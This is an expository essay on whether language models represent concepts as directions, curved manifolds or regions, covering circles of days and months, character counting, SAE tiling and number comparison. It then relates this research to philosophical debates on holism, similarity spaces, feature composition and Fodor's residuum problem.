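"Line" describes how the points connect, so a line has two ends and no loop, but it may bend. The strict mathematical definition of a manifold also requires smoothness, which nobody has established for language models. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

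They attribute the shapes to symmetries in language, following work by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues. Suppose that how similarly two days behave in text depends only on the number of days between them, and that the similarity falls as the gap grows. The pattern of similarities then stays the same if we move every day on by one. Once we subtract what all the days have in common, the two-dimensional layout that best preserves such a pattern puts day number k at

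(cos(k × 360°/7), sin(k × 360°/7))

which is a circle with the days in order. Months work the same way, with 12 in place of 7. Years and temperatures never return to their starting point, so they form open lines or coils. Colours need a surface because they vary both in hue, which runs in a circle, and in lightness. Real weekdays fit the assumption only roughly, since Saturday has more in common with Sunday than with Friday.

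If this explanation is right, a model could have a circle of weekdays merely because its training text has this pattern. A plot cannot show whether the model uses the circle, so the case for curved concepts depends on interventions.

### Circular days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined when several dimensions make up a single feature. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. A circle does not split in either way, because its two coordinates are usually both nonzero and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

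Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping the columns of an SAE's decoder by cosine similarity and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups formed circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. The helix that Bhalla and colleagues found for years in Llama may be a similar shape, since a helix looks like a circle from one end. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

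They then tested the models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8 although it has both circles, so a model can have the shape without being able to use it.

In the two larger models, the researchers intervened on the activation of the word "Monday". They fitted a linear map from the activation to a circle, moved the point to where another day would lie, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. The rest of the network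 therefore uses the position on the circle to identify the day in the question. The experiment does not show how the network then counts forward from that day.

### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) went further in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They followed a curved representation through most of a computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, investigating how the model counts the characters in a line. Much of a model's training text has lines of a fixed width. To continue such text correctly, the model must predict when a line will break, although it receives tokens, not an image of the page. On a 50-character line that already has 42 characters, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not.

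Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count of characters in the line, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely in six dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so the probe alone would have suggested a single "character count" direction. The team also found ten dictionary features that were active at different stretches of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. For most counts, two neighbouring features were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them.

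Removing the six-dimensional subspace did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

One reason for a model to store a single number on a curve is to keep neighbouring values distinct. To keep 150 counts equally far apart on a line, the vector for the last would have to be far longer than the vector for the first, but the model repeatedly rescales its activations to similar lengths. Giving each count its own dimension would solve this but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths.

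The other reason has to do with comparison. The model has to notice when the current count i is slightly below the line width k, and an attention head compares two vectors by applying a linear map and taking a dot product. If both numbers lay on a line, the result would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose that each number n lies on a circle at angle nφ. A head can rotate the count by a further εφ, and the dot product becomes

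cos((k − i − ε)φ)

which is largest when i is exactly ε below k. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. Before the head's transformation, the vectors for counts and line widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards it was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads with different offsets together gave a precise estimate of the space left.

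The last step is much closer to the direction view. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in two nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate bending, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. So one computation can depend on a curve at one stage and a linear boundary at another.

This is the best evidence that a model computes with a curved representation, but it concerns a quantity that researchers can count and label exactly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise.

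### Directions as the simplest manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues combine the two views in a model that they call the additive mixture of manifolds. An activation x is a sum of points

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

in which each m lies on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute to any one text. A sentence about a Wednesday in 1969 might combine a point on the circle of days with a point on the helix of years. A direction is the one-dimensional case, where the manifold is a ray and each point on it is a strength multiplied by a fixed vector. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use it to work out what SAEs should do with curved concepts, and they do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

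An SAE rebuilds activations from directions, so it has to approximate a circle of weekdays in one of several ways.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on the shape. The group is no larger than the number of dimensions the shape needs, which for a circle is two.
- **Tiling:** different features cover different parts of the shape, and the combination of active features gives the position. If the parts hardly overlap, Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering.
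- **Dilution:** this is tiling with a lot of redundancy. Many features are active at each point, the active sets overlap, and no small group can rebuild the whole shape.

With made-up numbers, the three outcomes for the days of the week might look like this (the second row is the shattered form of tiling):

| | Features for the days | Active on "Wednesday" | Active on "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|---|
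| Capture | 2 | Both | Both, at different strengths |
| Tiling | 7 | One | A different one |
| Dilution | 20 | 6 | 6, including 4 of the same |

Under capture, neither feature would have a sensible label, because each is only a coordinate. (The circle would also have to lie to one side of the origin, because features cannot have negative strengths.) Under shattering, the labels would be "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and the dictionary would look like a list of seven separate concepts, even though the model's activations would be the same as under capture.

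An SAE's settings affect how well it captures a shape. Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes contributing to each data point. SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at a time, and diluted them when they could use many more.

The researchers trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The types differed mainly in how they enforced sparsity, and the main analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the activations. For each manifold, the researchers selected the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the selected features reconstructed it. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold needed, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for years,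 some features were active on years ending in a particular digit, and others covered a decade. In the manifold for days, different features covered different parts of the circle, but the boundaries between them depended on the type of SAE.

A feature labelled "Wednesday" is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate unit for Wednesday, because an SAE could produce one by dividing a circle into segments. Bhalla and colleagues think the same effect could explain why SAEs often learn different features in different training runs. The researchers recover some of the shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

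Mackey and colleagues also steered the model from one day of the week to the next. They averaged the activations for each day, moved an activation in small steps from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, and asked "What day is it?" The answer probabilities changed smoothly. This is only modest evidence for a curve, because a network's output always changes continuously with its activations. The steps between neighbouring days were also straight, so the experiment did not test whether following the curve works better than cutting across it. They cite a more direct comparison by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, in which steering along manifolds moved a model smoothly between choices, whereas steering off them could ruin its fluency.

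### Concepts as regions

The word "red" covers many shades, so it doesn't correspond to a single point on a surface of colours. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), long before large language models, that a property such as red is a region of a space. People compare things within these spaces, whose dimensions are ways things can be similar, such as hue and brightness. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. One way to get such regions is to choose a typical example of each colour and assign every shade to the nearest example. A richer concept such as "apple" combines regions from several spaces, including those for colour, shape and taste.

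Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, looked for regions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method treats each activation as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary within that region, and z says how far x lies along each of them. Unlike the directions in an SAE's dictionary, these directions apply only locally.

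Some regions were broad, such as one for films whose local directions separated genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National" whose local directions depended on the context. Some concepts took up several neighbouring regions, and those for "emotions" were each interpretable on their own. To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation h part of the way towards a region's centre μ, replacing h with (1 − α)h + αμ. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE features, typically scoring about twice as high on a combination of coherence and fit to the intended concept.

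If a concept is a region, two different points can belong to it, but someone has to decide where each region ends. Shafran and colleagues chose the number of regions in advance, trying values from 1,000 to 32,000. As the number rose, Gemma's regions became narrower and more closely tied to particular tokens, whereas most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. This suggests a real difference between the models, but it also means that "films" might be one region or twenty, depending on the number chosen. Unlike Gärdenfors's regions, which depend on which things people find similar, these depend on where activations cluster.

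Superposition creates a further difficulty because a text can mention Wednesday and be in French, and its activation then reflects both. With seven days and five languages, a dictionary of locations needs 35 entries to cover every combination, while a dictionary whose entries can be added together needs only 12. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, points that closely cover the combinations of two manifolds cannot also lie close to each manifold separately. The proof applies to dictionaries that consist only of points. Shafran and colleagues' regions also allow movement within each region, which could account for some of the second concept. Even so, when Bhalla and colleagues trained the same kind of model for comparison, it explained only about 55 percent of the variation in Llama's activations.

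### Wednesday as a concept or a point

If a language model represents the days of the week as a circle, it is unclear whether "Wednesday" is a concept or only a value of the concept "day of the week", just as 70 degrees is a value of temperature.

Engels and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a day such as Wednesday is only a value on a circle. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday on the circle and the late version closer to Tuesday, so the points between days also have meaning. By their definition of a feature, the whole circle is the smallest unit, so changing Wednesday to Thursday moves the activation within a single feature.

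However, the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral look less continuous in ordinary text, where the activations gather at seven points with nothing between them. A position on the circle also represents only a day's place in the week. Someone who has the concepts of Sunday and Wednesday may also know that many offices are closed on Sundays, or know about Ash Wednesday. A model that has this information must store it outside the circle or recover it from the position in a later layer. On this reading, Wednesday is a concept in its own right, and the circle represents one kind of relation between it and the other days.

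The choice affects how finely we distinguish concepts. "Wednesday" and "the day after Tuesday" refer to the same day, so a model that places phrases on the circle by the day they refer to would put both at the same point. Position on the circle would then distinguish concepts of days by reference but not by sense.

To help decide between the two readings, researchers could change only an activation's position on the circle, from Wednesday to Sunday, and ask the model whether the post office is open. If the answer changed, the position would account for much of the concept's role in the model. Engels and colleagues' intervention cannot settle this, because they replaced everything outside the circle with an average and tested only questions about order.

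The answer may also differ from one manifold to another. Few people would say that 71 and 72 degrees are separate concepts, although a model can represent them at separate points. Colour words fit regions better, because each covers a continuous range of shades. The days of the week are harder to classify because they have names and sharp boundaries but also a continuous order.

### When a model does not use the curve

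In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (September 2026) presented evidence that a model can contain a curve without computing with it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". The model's activations for numbers formed a curve, but the comparison depended on a single direction.

The researchers ran the model on one pair, such as 99 and 61, and then on another, such as 12 and 61. During the second run, they replaced only the component of the first number's layer 13 activation along that direction with the component from the first run. The model then output 12 as the maximum of 12 and 61. It still had access to the number 12 but treated it as the larger number. On held-out pairs, changing this one dimension out of 3,584 had the predicted effect 94 percent of the time.

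In the next layer, the model adds the two numbers together along nearly perpendicular directions:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and f₁ and f₂ set the spacing, which need not be even. A straight boundary in the resulting plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and others combine the results. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons that perform much of this computation.

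This finding is compatible with the counting study because the two tasks require different kinds of score. Deciding which of two numbers is larger takes a score that keeps rising as one of them grows, which a direction provides. To detect that a line is nearly full, a model needs a score that peaks when two numbers are close, and a curve makes that possible. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered concepts that don't repeat in a cycle, which excludes weekdays. They showed that the direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the model would fail without it.

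Even for months, which the model does represent as a circle, it may not do arithmetic by moving around that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The circle of months was present at the word "August". If the model found the answer by moving six places around it, a circle for the answer should also have appeared at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. They could not reliably find one before layers 22 to 25.

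To find the month six months after August, the model apparently treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a month question into a sum, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and the probability of a month never rose. The same 28 neurons at layer 18 help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent.

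The addition itself uses circles, but with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle with period 10, but different positions on circles with longer periods. The result is therefore evidence against the circle of months as the mechanism for this task, but not against curved representations in general.

It also limits what we can conclude from Engels and colleagues' interventions, which used other models from 2023 and 2024. Moving "Monday" around the circle would change the answer even if a later layer turned the day into a number before adding. The model would then represent August in two ways, as a point on a circle of twelve months at one stage and as the number 8 at another.

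### How directions can form a curve

Activations can form a curve even when each one is a sum of directions, so curves and directions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Suppose that an activation is a(1, 0) + b(0, 1), where a and b are the strengths of two features and range from 0 to 1. If a and b vary independently, the activations fill a square. If they always satisfy a² + b² = 1, the activations lie on a quarter of a circle. Adding the directions (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the same way completes the circle. The curve comes entirely from how the strengths depend on each other.

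Mackey and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the activation space of the linear hypothesis to a honeycomb, with walls between directions that can be active together. When the strengths of two directions are heavily correlated, the wall between them becomes a hoop. "Correlated" has to mean dependent in a broad sense here, because the ordinary correlation between the two coordinates is zero around a complete circle. Under the resulting "weak" linear representation hypothesis, activations are sums of a few independent directions and a few curved pieces, which is close to Bhalla and colleagues' additive mixture.

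Researchers tested whether the linear and curved components of activations can be separated in a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network used circles to add numbers on a "clock" with 53 hours, and directions to copy a list of eight numbers that were mostly zero. With only the linear part of each activation, the network could still copy, but its addition fell to chance. With only the curved part, it could still add but copied badly. Of the 28 features in an SAE trained on the same activations, 22 tiled the shape that the network used for addition and 6 were for copying. The separation was unusually clean because the network, unlike large language models, had enough dimensions to keep everything at right angles.

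This reconciliation leaves open whether the unit is the circle or the directions that make it up. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how the coordinates vary together, which in turn depends on the texts in the sample. In texts that mention only Saturday and Sunday, the days would occupy two points on the circle. A line passes through both, so the feature would be one-dimensional by the same definition.

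## The view that meaning lies in relations among representations

On the circle of weekdays, Wednesday lies next to Tuesday and Thursday and further from Saturday. If we rotated the circle or moved it elsewhere in activation space, the coordinates would change but these relations would stay the same. Holists about meaning think that words in general get their meaning in a similar way, from their relations to many other words.

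Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models embody a form of holism. They use the philosopher Eli Dresner's definition, which requires the relations among words to be "constitutive", meaning that these relations make words mean what they do rather than merely reflecting it. They illustrate this with an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for its meat, while French has "mouton" for both. "Sheep" and "mouton" can refer to the same animal, but Saussure held that they differ in value because only "sheep" contrasts with a separate word for the meat. An atomist would reply that "sheep" would mean the same if English had no word for mutton.

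### Similar words in similar surroundings

The case for holism about models starts from the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod and colleagues illustrate it with made-up counts of how often three animal words occur near three other words:

| Animal word | Near "bark" | Near "paws" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 77 | 50 | 3 |
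| "cat" | 4 | 48 | 2 |
| "bird" | 10 | 0 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird", so the counts alone place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "bird".

Since about 2013, researchers have usually trained networks to predict words instead of counting them. Word2vec, for example, learns to fill in a missing word from the words around it. Its vector for a word is the set of weights, often about 300, connecting that word to the network's middle layer. Large language models still start from a table of embeddings, but they use attention to adjust each token's vector to its context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* treats them as a generalisation of the older methods, with token embeddings as "effectively the lexicon". Grindrod and colleagues argue that these models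 are holistic because they represent a word by its distribution among other words. Their argument leaves out chatbots' further training on human feedback.

A model could learn meanings from such relations even if meanings do not consist of them. People may write "bark" near "dog" because of what both words already mean, in which case the model infers meanings from their effects. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and set it aside. In his later paper on SAEs, Grindrod aims more modestly to describe the picture of meaning that seems implicit in language models, without concluding from their success that it is correct. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) raises another difficulty, that of explaining how words connect to anything in the world if they get their meanings from other words. It suggests that holists may struggle with this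 only because reference is hard to explain.

### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Holism has long had trouble explaining communication. If a word's meaning depends on all its relations to other words, a change to one word affects the rest, and two people with slightly different vocabularies never mean exactly the same thing by any word. Holists often reply that people need only similar meanings to understand each other. The philosopher Paul Churchland offered a way to measure that similarity. He treated a concept as a position in a many-dimensional space, where similar concepts lie close together. In one of his examples, a space of faces, one dimension might be the width of the nose.

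Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that such a space only restates the problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a claim of similarity is empty until we specify the respect.
2. In a space, the dimensions specify it. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the person, faces that look alike might no longer lie close together.
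3. Something must therefore make one set of dimensions the right one. It is not obvious, for instance, why we should locate apples in a space of colours and not red in a space of fruits.
4. Something must also give the dimensions their own meanings. If a redness dimension got its meaning from its relation to concepts such as "apple", the account would be circular. If it got its meaning from a causal link to red things, a similar link to dogs could give "dog" its meaning, and the space would be unnecessary.
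5. Different people's spaces have different dimensions. One person may believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space then has an extra dimension, and the theory does not define how similar their two concepts of Nebraska are.

A theory of similar meaning must therefore explain when two dimensions are the same, which is as hard as explaining when two meanings are the same.

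The animal words show how much depends on the choice of dimensions. These are the cosine similarities with all three columns and with one column missing:

| Pair | All columns | Without "bark" | Without "paws" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "cat" | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| "dog" and "bird" | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| "cat" and "bird" | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Removing the "bark" column makes the vectors for "dog" and "cat" point in almost exactly the same direction, and "cat" becomes ten times as similar to "bird" if we remove the "paws" column. It is reasonable to include each column, and the counts don't determine which ones to keep.

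Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity would be enough, even in a fixed space. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his state would be similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" would be false. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a stone that closely resembles one.

Another drawback of using similarity to individuate concepts is that it is not transitive. Suppose two representations count as the same concept when their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. If three vectors lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the middle vector has a similarity of 0.87 to each of the others, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other. The middle vector therefore counts as the same concept as each of the outer two, even though they count as different concepts from each other.

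### Comparing networks by their distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to others but denied that this makes different spaces impossible to compare. Their method needs no information about what the dimensions stand for. For every pair of inputs i and j, it computes the distance between the network's two activations:

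d(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

It then correlates the distances in one network with those in the other. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the correlation, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the same light readings in four different encodings, as if they belonged to species with different sense organs. Five networks learned from each encoding, and each had three units in its middle layer. For each network, the distances between its representations of every pair of samples were compared with those in other networks. The distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across three of the encodings. Correlations were somewhat lower for the fourth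 encoding, which only numbered the samples in order. Laakso and Cottrell also found similar representations in networks with different numbers of middle units.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Two of the encodings were almost perfectly correlated before training, so the networks that used them were bound to have much in common. The binary encoding is a better test, because its distances correlated only about 0.6 with those of the other two. But all the networks learned the same five labels, which tends to push samples with the same label together.

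Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland, who had cited this work, was confusing two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position along it is that neuron's level of activity. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property such as redness. Even a perfect match between two neural spaces would therefore not show that their contents match without further argument. They imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If we placed the same neurons in a larger brain and kept the connections among them, that activity might have a different function or none.

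The correlations cannot decide this dispute, because Laakso and Cottrell assume that the distances give the representations their content, while Fodor and Lepore assume that content is something more. The method does solve a narrower problem by making it possible to compare spaces with different dimensions.

Neuroscientists later adopted a similar approach to compare brains with computer models. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) explains that it is otherwise hard to decide which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism. If every red object in a set of test images were also round, for example, a network that responded to colour and one that responded to shape could have the same pattern of distances. Researchers also have no agreed measure for comparing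 the spaces. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods", so researchers who avoid choosing the dimensions must still choose a measure.

### Meaning as a list of neighbours

Grindrod and colleagues give a reply that requires less than a full set of distances. On what they call the differential view, a word's meaning depends on which other words are near it, not on its coordinates. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in a space of 50 dimensions and in one of 300, that is a reason to think both spaces represent it in the same way. William Hamilton and colleagues relied on this idea in 2016, when they aligned spaces built from texts of different periods. They checked the result by seeing whether words' neighbours reflected known changes in meaning, such as the change in "awful" from awe-inspiring to bad.

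Grindrod and colleagues also argue that the dimensions of a trained model do not need to be meaningful. In a count model, a dimension records how often a word occurs near some other word, which is a fact about texts and not a meaning. In a neural network, a dimension usually has no interpretation. On their view, the space is only a convenient way to draw a network of words with stronger and weaker links, an image they take from the philosopher Mary Hesse. They regard the number of dimensions as a practical matter, since too few would lose part of the pattern and extra ones would be redundant.

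This is a good answer to what gives the dimensions their meaning, but only a partial answer to which dimensions to use. In all three versions of the animal table, "dog" and "cat" are each other's nearest neighbours, although their similarity ranges from 0.61 to 1.00. Neighbours are therefore more stable than angles. But the nearest neighbour of "bird" is "dog" in two versions and "cat" in the version without "paws".

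Grindrod and colleagues tested how much a word's neighbours change when a model learns from more text. They built a count model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) and rebuilt it after adding an Ernest Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. They also trained Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

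| Word | Added text | Uses before the addition | Nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | Hemingway story | 1,405 | All 9, in the same order |
| "glass" | Hemingway story | 2 | None of 9 |
| "can" | Encyclopedia | Very many | All 10, with the last two swapped |
| "atomism" | Encyclopedia | 9 | 7 of 10 |

Hemingway's story is set in a café and uses "glass" five times. The neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". The encyclopedia uses "atomism" 662 times, so even a large addition left most of that word's neighbours unchanged. Word2vec starts from random weights, so chance may explain part of the change.

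These results answer the worry about communication well. New text changed the neighbours of rare words but hardly affected those of common words, roughly as we would expect meanings to change. A critic can still ask how similar two people's meanings must be for them to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree. For example, a guest who says yes to peas and is served marrowfat peas, which he dislikes, discovers a difference in meaning that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Alternatively, they suggest that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood.

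The lists are weaker evidence that neighbours determine meaning. In the Stein model, "know" is closer to "it" than to "see" or "think", apparently because common words occur near almost everything. The second-nearest neighbour of "can" is "must", although "you can go" and "you must go" mean different things. The seven neighbours that "atomism" kept include "hermeneutics", "Marxian" and "dialectical". From these seven, a reader could tell that "atomism" names a school of thought, but not which one. A representation could therefore keep its neighbours and still fail the test of staying distinct from related concepts.

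On the holist view, a word's neighbours also get their meanings from their own neighbours, so only the overall pattern of relations can determine meaning. But a pattern can be too regular to distinguish its members. If the days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, Wednesday and Sunday would have the same set of distances to the other six days. To distinguish them, a holist would need links to something outside the circle, such as the word "church".

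### Words as sums of features

SAEs suggest a different explanation of why words have the neighbours they do. "King" may be close to "queen" and "prince" because all three contain some of the same features. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view, on which the meaning of "king" might be a sum of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family", each to some degree. Context would then change a word's features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" and "large" from "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft".

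Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a similar theory of word meaning in 1963, before Fodor turned to atomism. In such theories, "bachelor" consists of parts such as "male" and "unmarried", and each part is either present or absent, whereas features can be present to any degree. Fodor and Lepore point out that a list of yes-or-no features is a special case of a vector space, so the mathematics of the two views is closely related. But holists explain a word's meaning by its neighbours, while defenders of feature composition explain both the meaning and the neighbours by the word's parts.

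Grindrod rejects a simple argument for the feature composition view: an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so those features must be the parts of whatever the activation means. In Grindrod's analogy, we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words by combining shared strips. The strips would be parts of the printed sheets, but we could learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

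Reconstructing a vector from parts is weak evidence for the same reason. The vector (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) and (1, 1), but also of (3, 0) and (0, 1), and neither pair is more correct than the other. Grindrod accepts that the feature composition view has better evidence than this, because people can often interpret features and could not interpret the strips. The case for the view therefore depends on what the features turn out to be.

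A plain sum also has trouble with order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its activation were only the sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7, it would be the same for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not give different answers. They propose that networks bind each item to its role before adding:

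f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

Here each f is the vector for a number, each r is the vector for a position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The same method can distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". On simple sentences of this form, it explained more than 60 percent of the variation in activations at the full stop in three language models. An SAE could also distinguish these sentences by using separate features for "chef as subject" and "chef as object", but its features would then no longer be a list of basic meanings.

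### The residuum problem

Fodor later gave several reasons for abandoning the idea that word meanings have parts. Willard Van Orman Quine had argued that we cannot separate what is true by definition from what is true as a matter of fact without circularity, so nothing would settle which parts belong to a definition. Few words beyond "bachelor" and "vixen" had convincing definitions. There was also little evidence that children learn the parts before the wholes. Grindrod thinks the feature composition view has some reply to each objection. Features come from large amounts of real language use rather than philosophers' reflection, and definitions may have been hard to find because people expected each part to be simply present or absent.

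Another objection, the residuum problem, is harder to answer. Fodor, in *Prototypes and Compositionality*, a chapter of his book *Concepts* (1998), compares "bachelor" with "red". If we take "unmarried" out of "bachelor", we are left with "male", which is a perfectly good meaning. "Red" seems to contain "colour", since anything red is coloured. So suppose that

red = colour + F

F must separate red from blue and green without itself being a colour. Only "red" seems to do this, but "red" already implies "colour", so including "colour" in the definition is redundant. Fodor thinks the problem is general. A dog is an animal and a chair is a piece of furniture, but the only properties that seem to complete the definitions are being a dog and being a chair.

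One solution Fodor discusses keeps the inference from "red" to "coloured" without treating being coloured as part of the concept red. It relies on a rule that whatever is red is coloured, which philosophers call a meaning postulate. Such a rule connects two whole concepts, so it fits the view that meaning lies in relations better than the view that meaning is a sum of features.

Subtracting one concept's vector from another's in activation space always leaves a vector. Choe and colleagues, for example, represent "mammal" as the "animal" vector plus a second vector at right angles to it. But it is hard to say what a text would be about if its activation contained the second vector and nothing of "animal". Subtraction can therefore leave a vector that corresponds to no meaning in language.

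The problem is worse if one meaning can contain another to a degree. If "king" contains "royal" at a certain strength, Grindrod doesn't explain what halving that strength would mean. On Liu and colleagues' account of directions, it could mean less certainty that the text is about royalty. That would explain the number, but the number would then measure certainty about the text rather than how much "royal" there is in the meaning of "king".

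Fodor's chapter also criticises an earlier theory that resembles the feature composition view more closely than definitions do. Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson represented a concept as a set of weighted features, so that "apple" might include "red" with a fairly high weight. To get "purple apple", they replaced "red" with "purple" and raised the weight. Fodor objected that apples are only typically red, whereas purple apples must be purple, so "purple" would need an infinite weight. An SAE's feature strengths are also finite, and raising one cannot make a typical property necessary. A language model could record the difference in some other way, but then feature strengths would not capture the whole meaning.

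### What "growing" consists of

The four features that Grindrod found active on "growing" in an early SAE dictionary allow a direct look at the parts. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* says "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth", and the features reach these strengths on that word:

| What the feature responds to | Activation, as a share of that feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45.4% |
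| Words that predict "me" or "myself" | 15.0% |
| Endings in "-ing" | 12.4% |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8.3% |

Each percentage is relative to that feature's own highest value, so the four percentages are not shares of the meaning. Even so, Grindrod argues that the "grow" feature carries most of the core meaning. This is close to the residuum problem, because the main component of "growing" is "grow". The "-ing" feature is about grammar, and the one that predicts "me" or "myself" is partly about the surrounding words.

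The features also seem to identify the word better than its sense. According to its automatic label, the "grow" feature responds most strongly when something literally increases in size or quantity. In Melville's sentence, "growing" means "becoming", which none of the four labels mentions. But this dictionary comes from a network with only one layer, so a larger model might separate the two senses.

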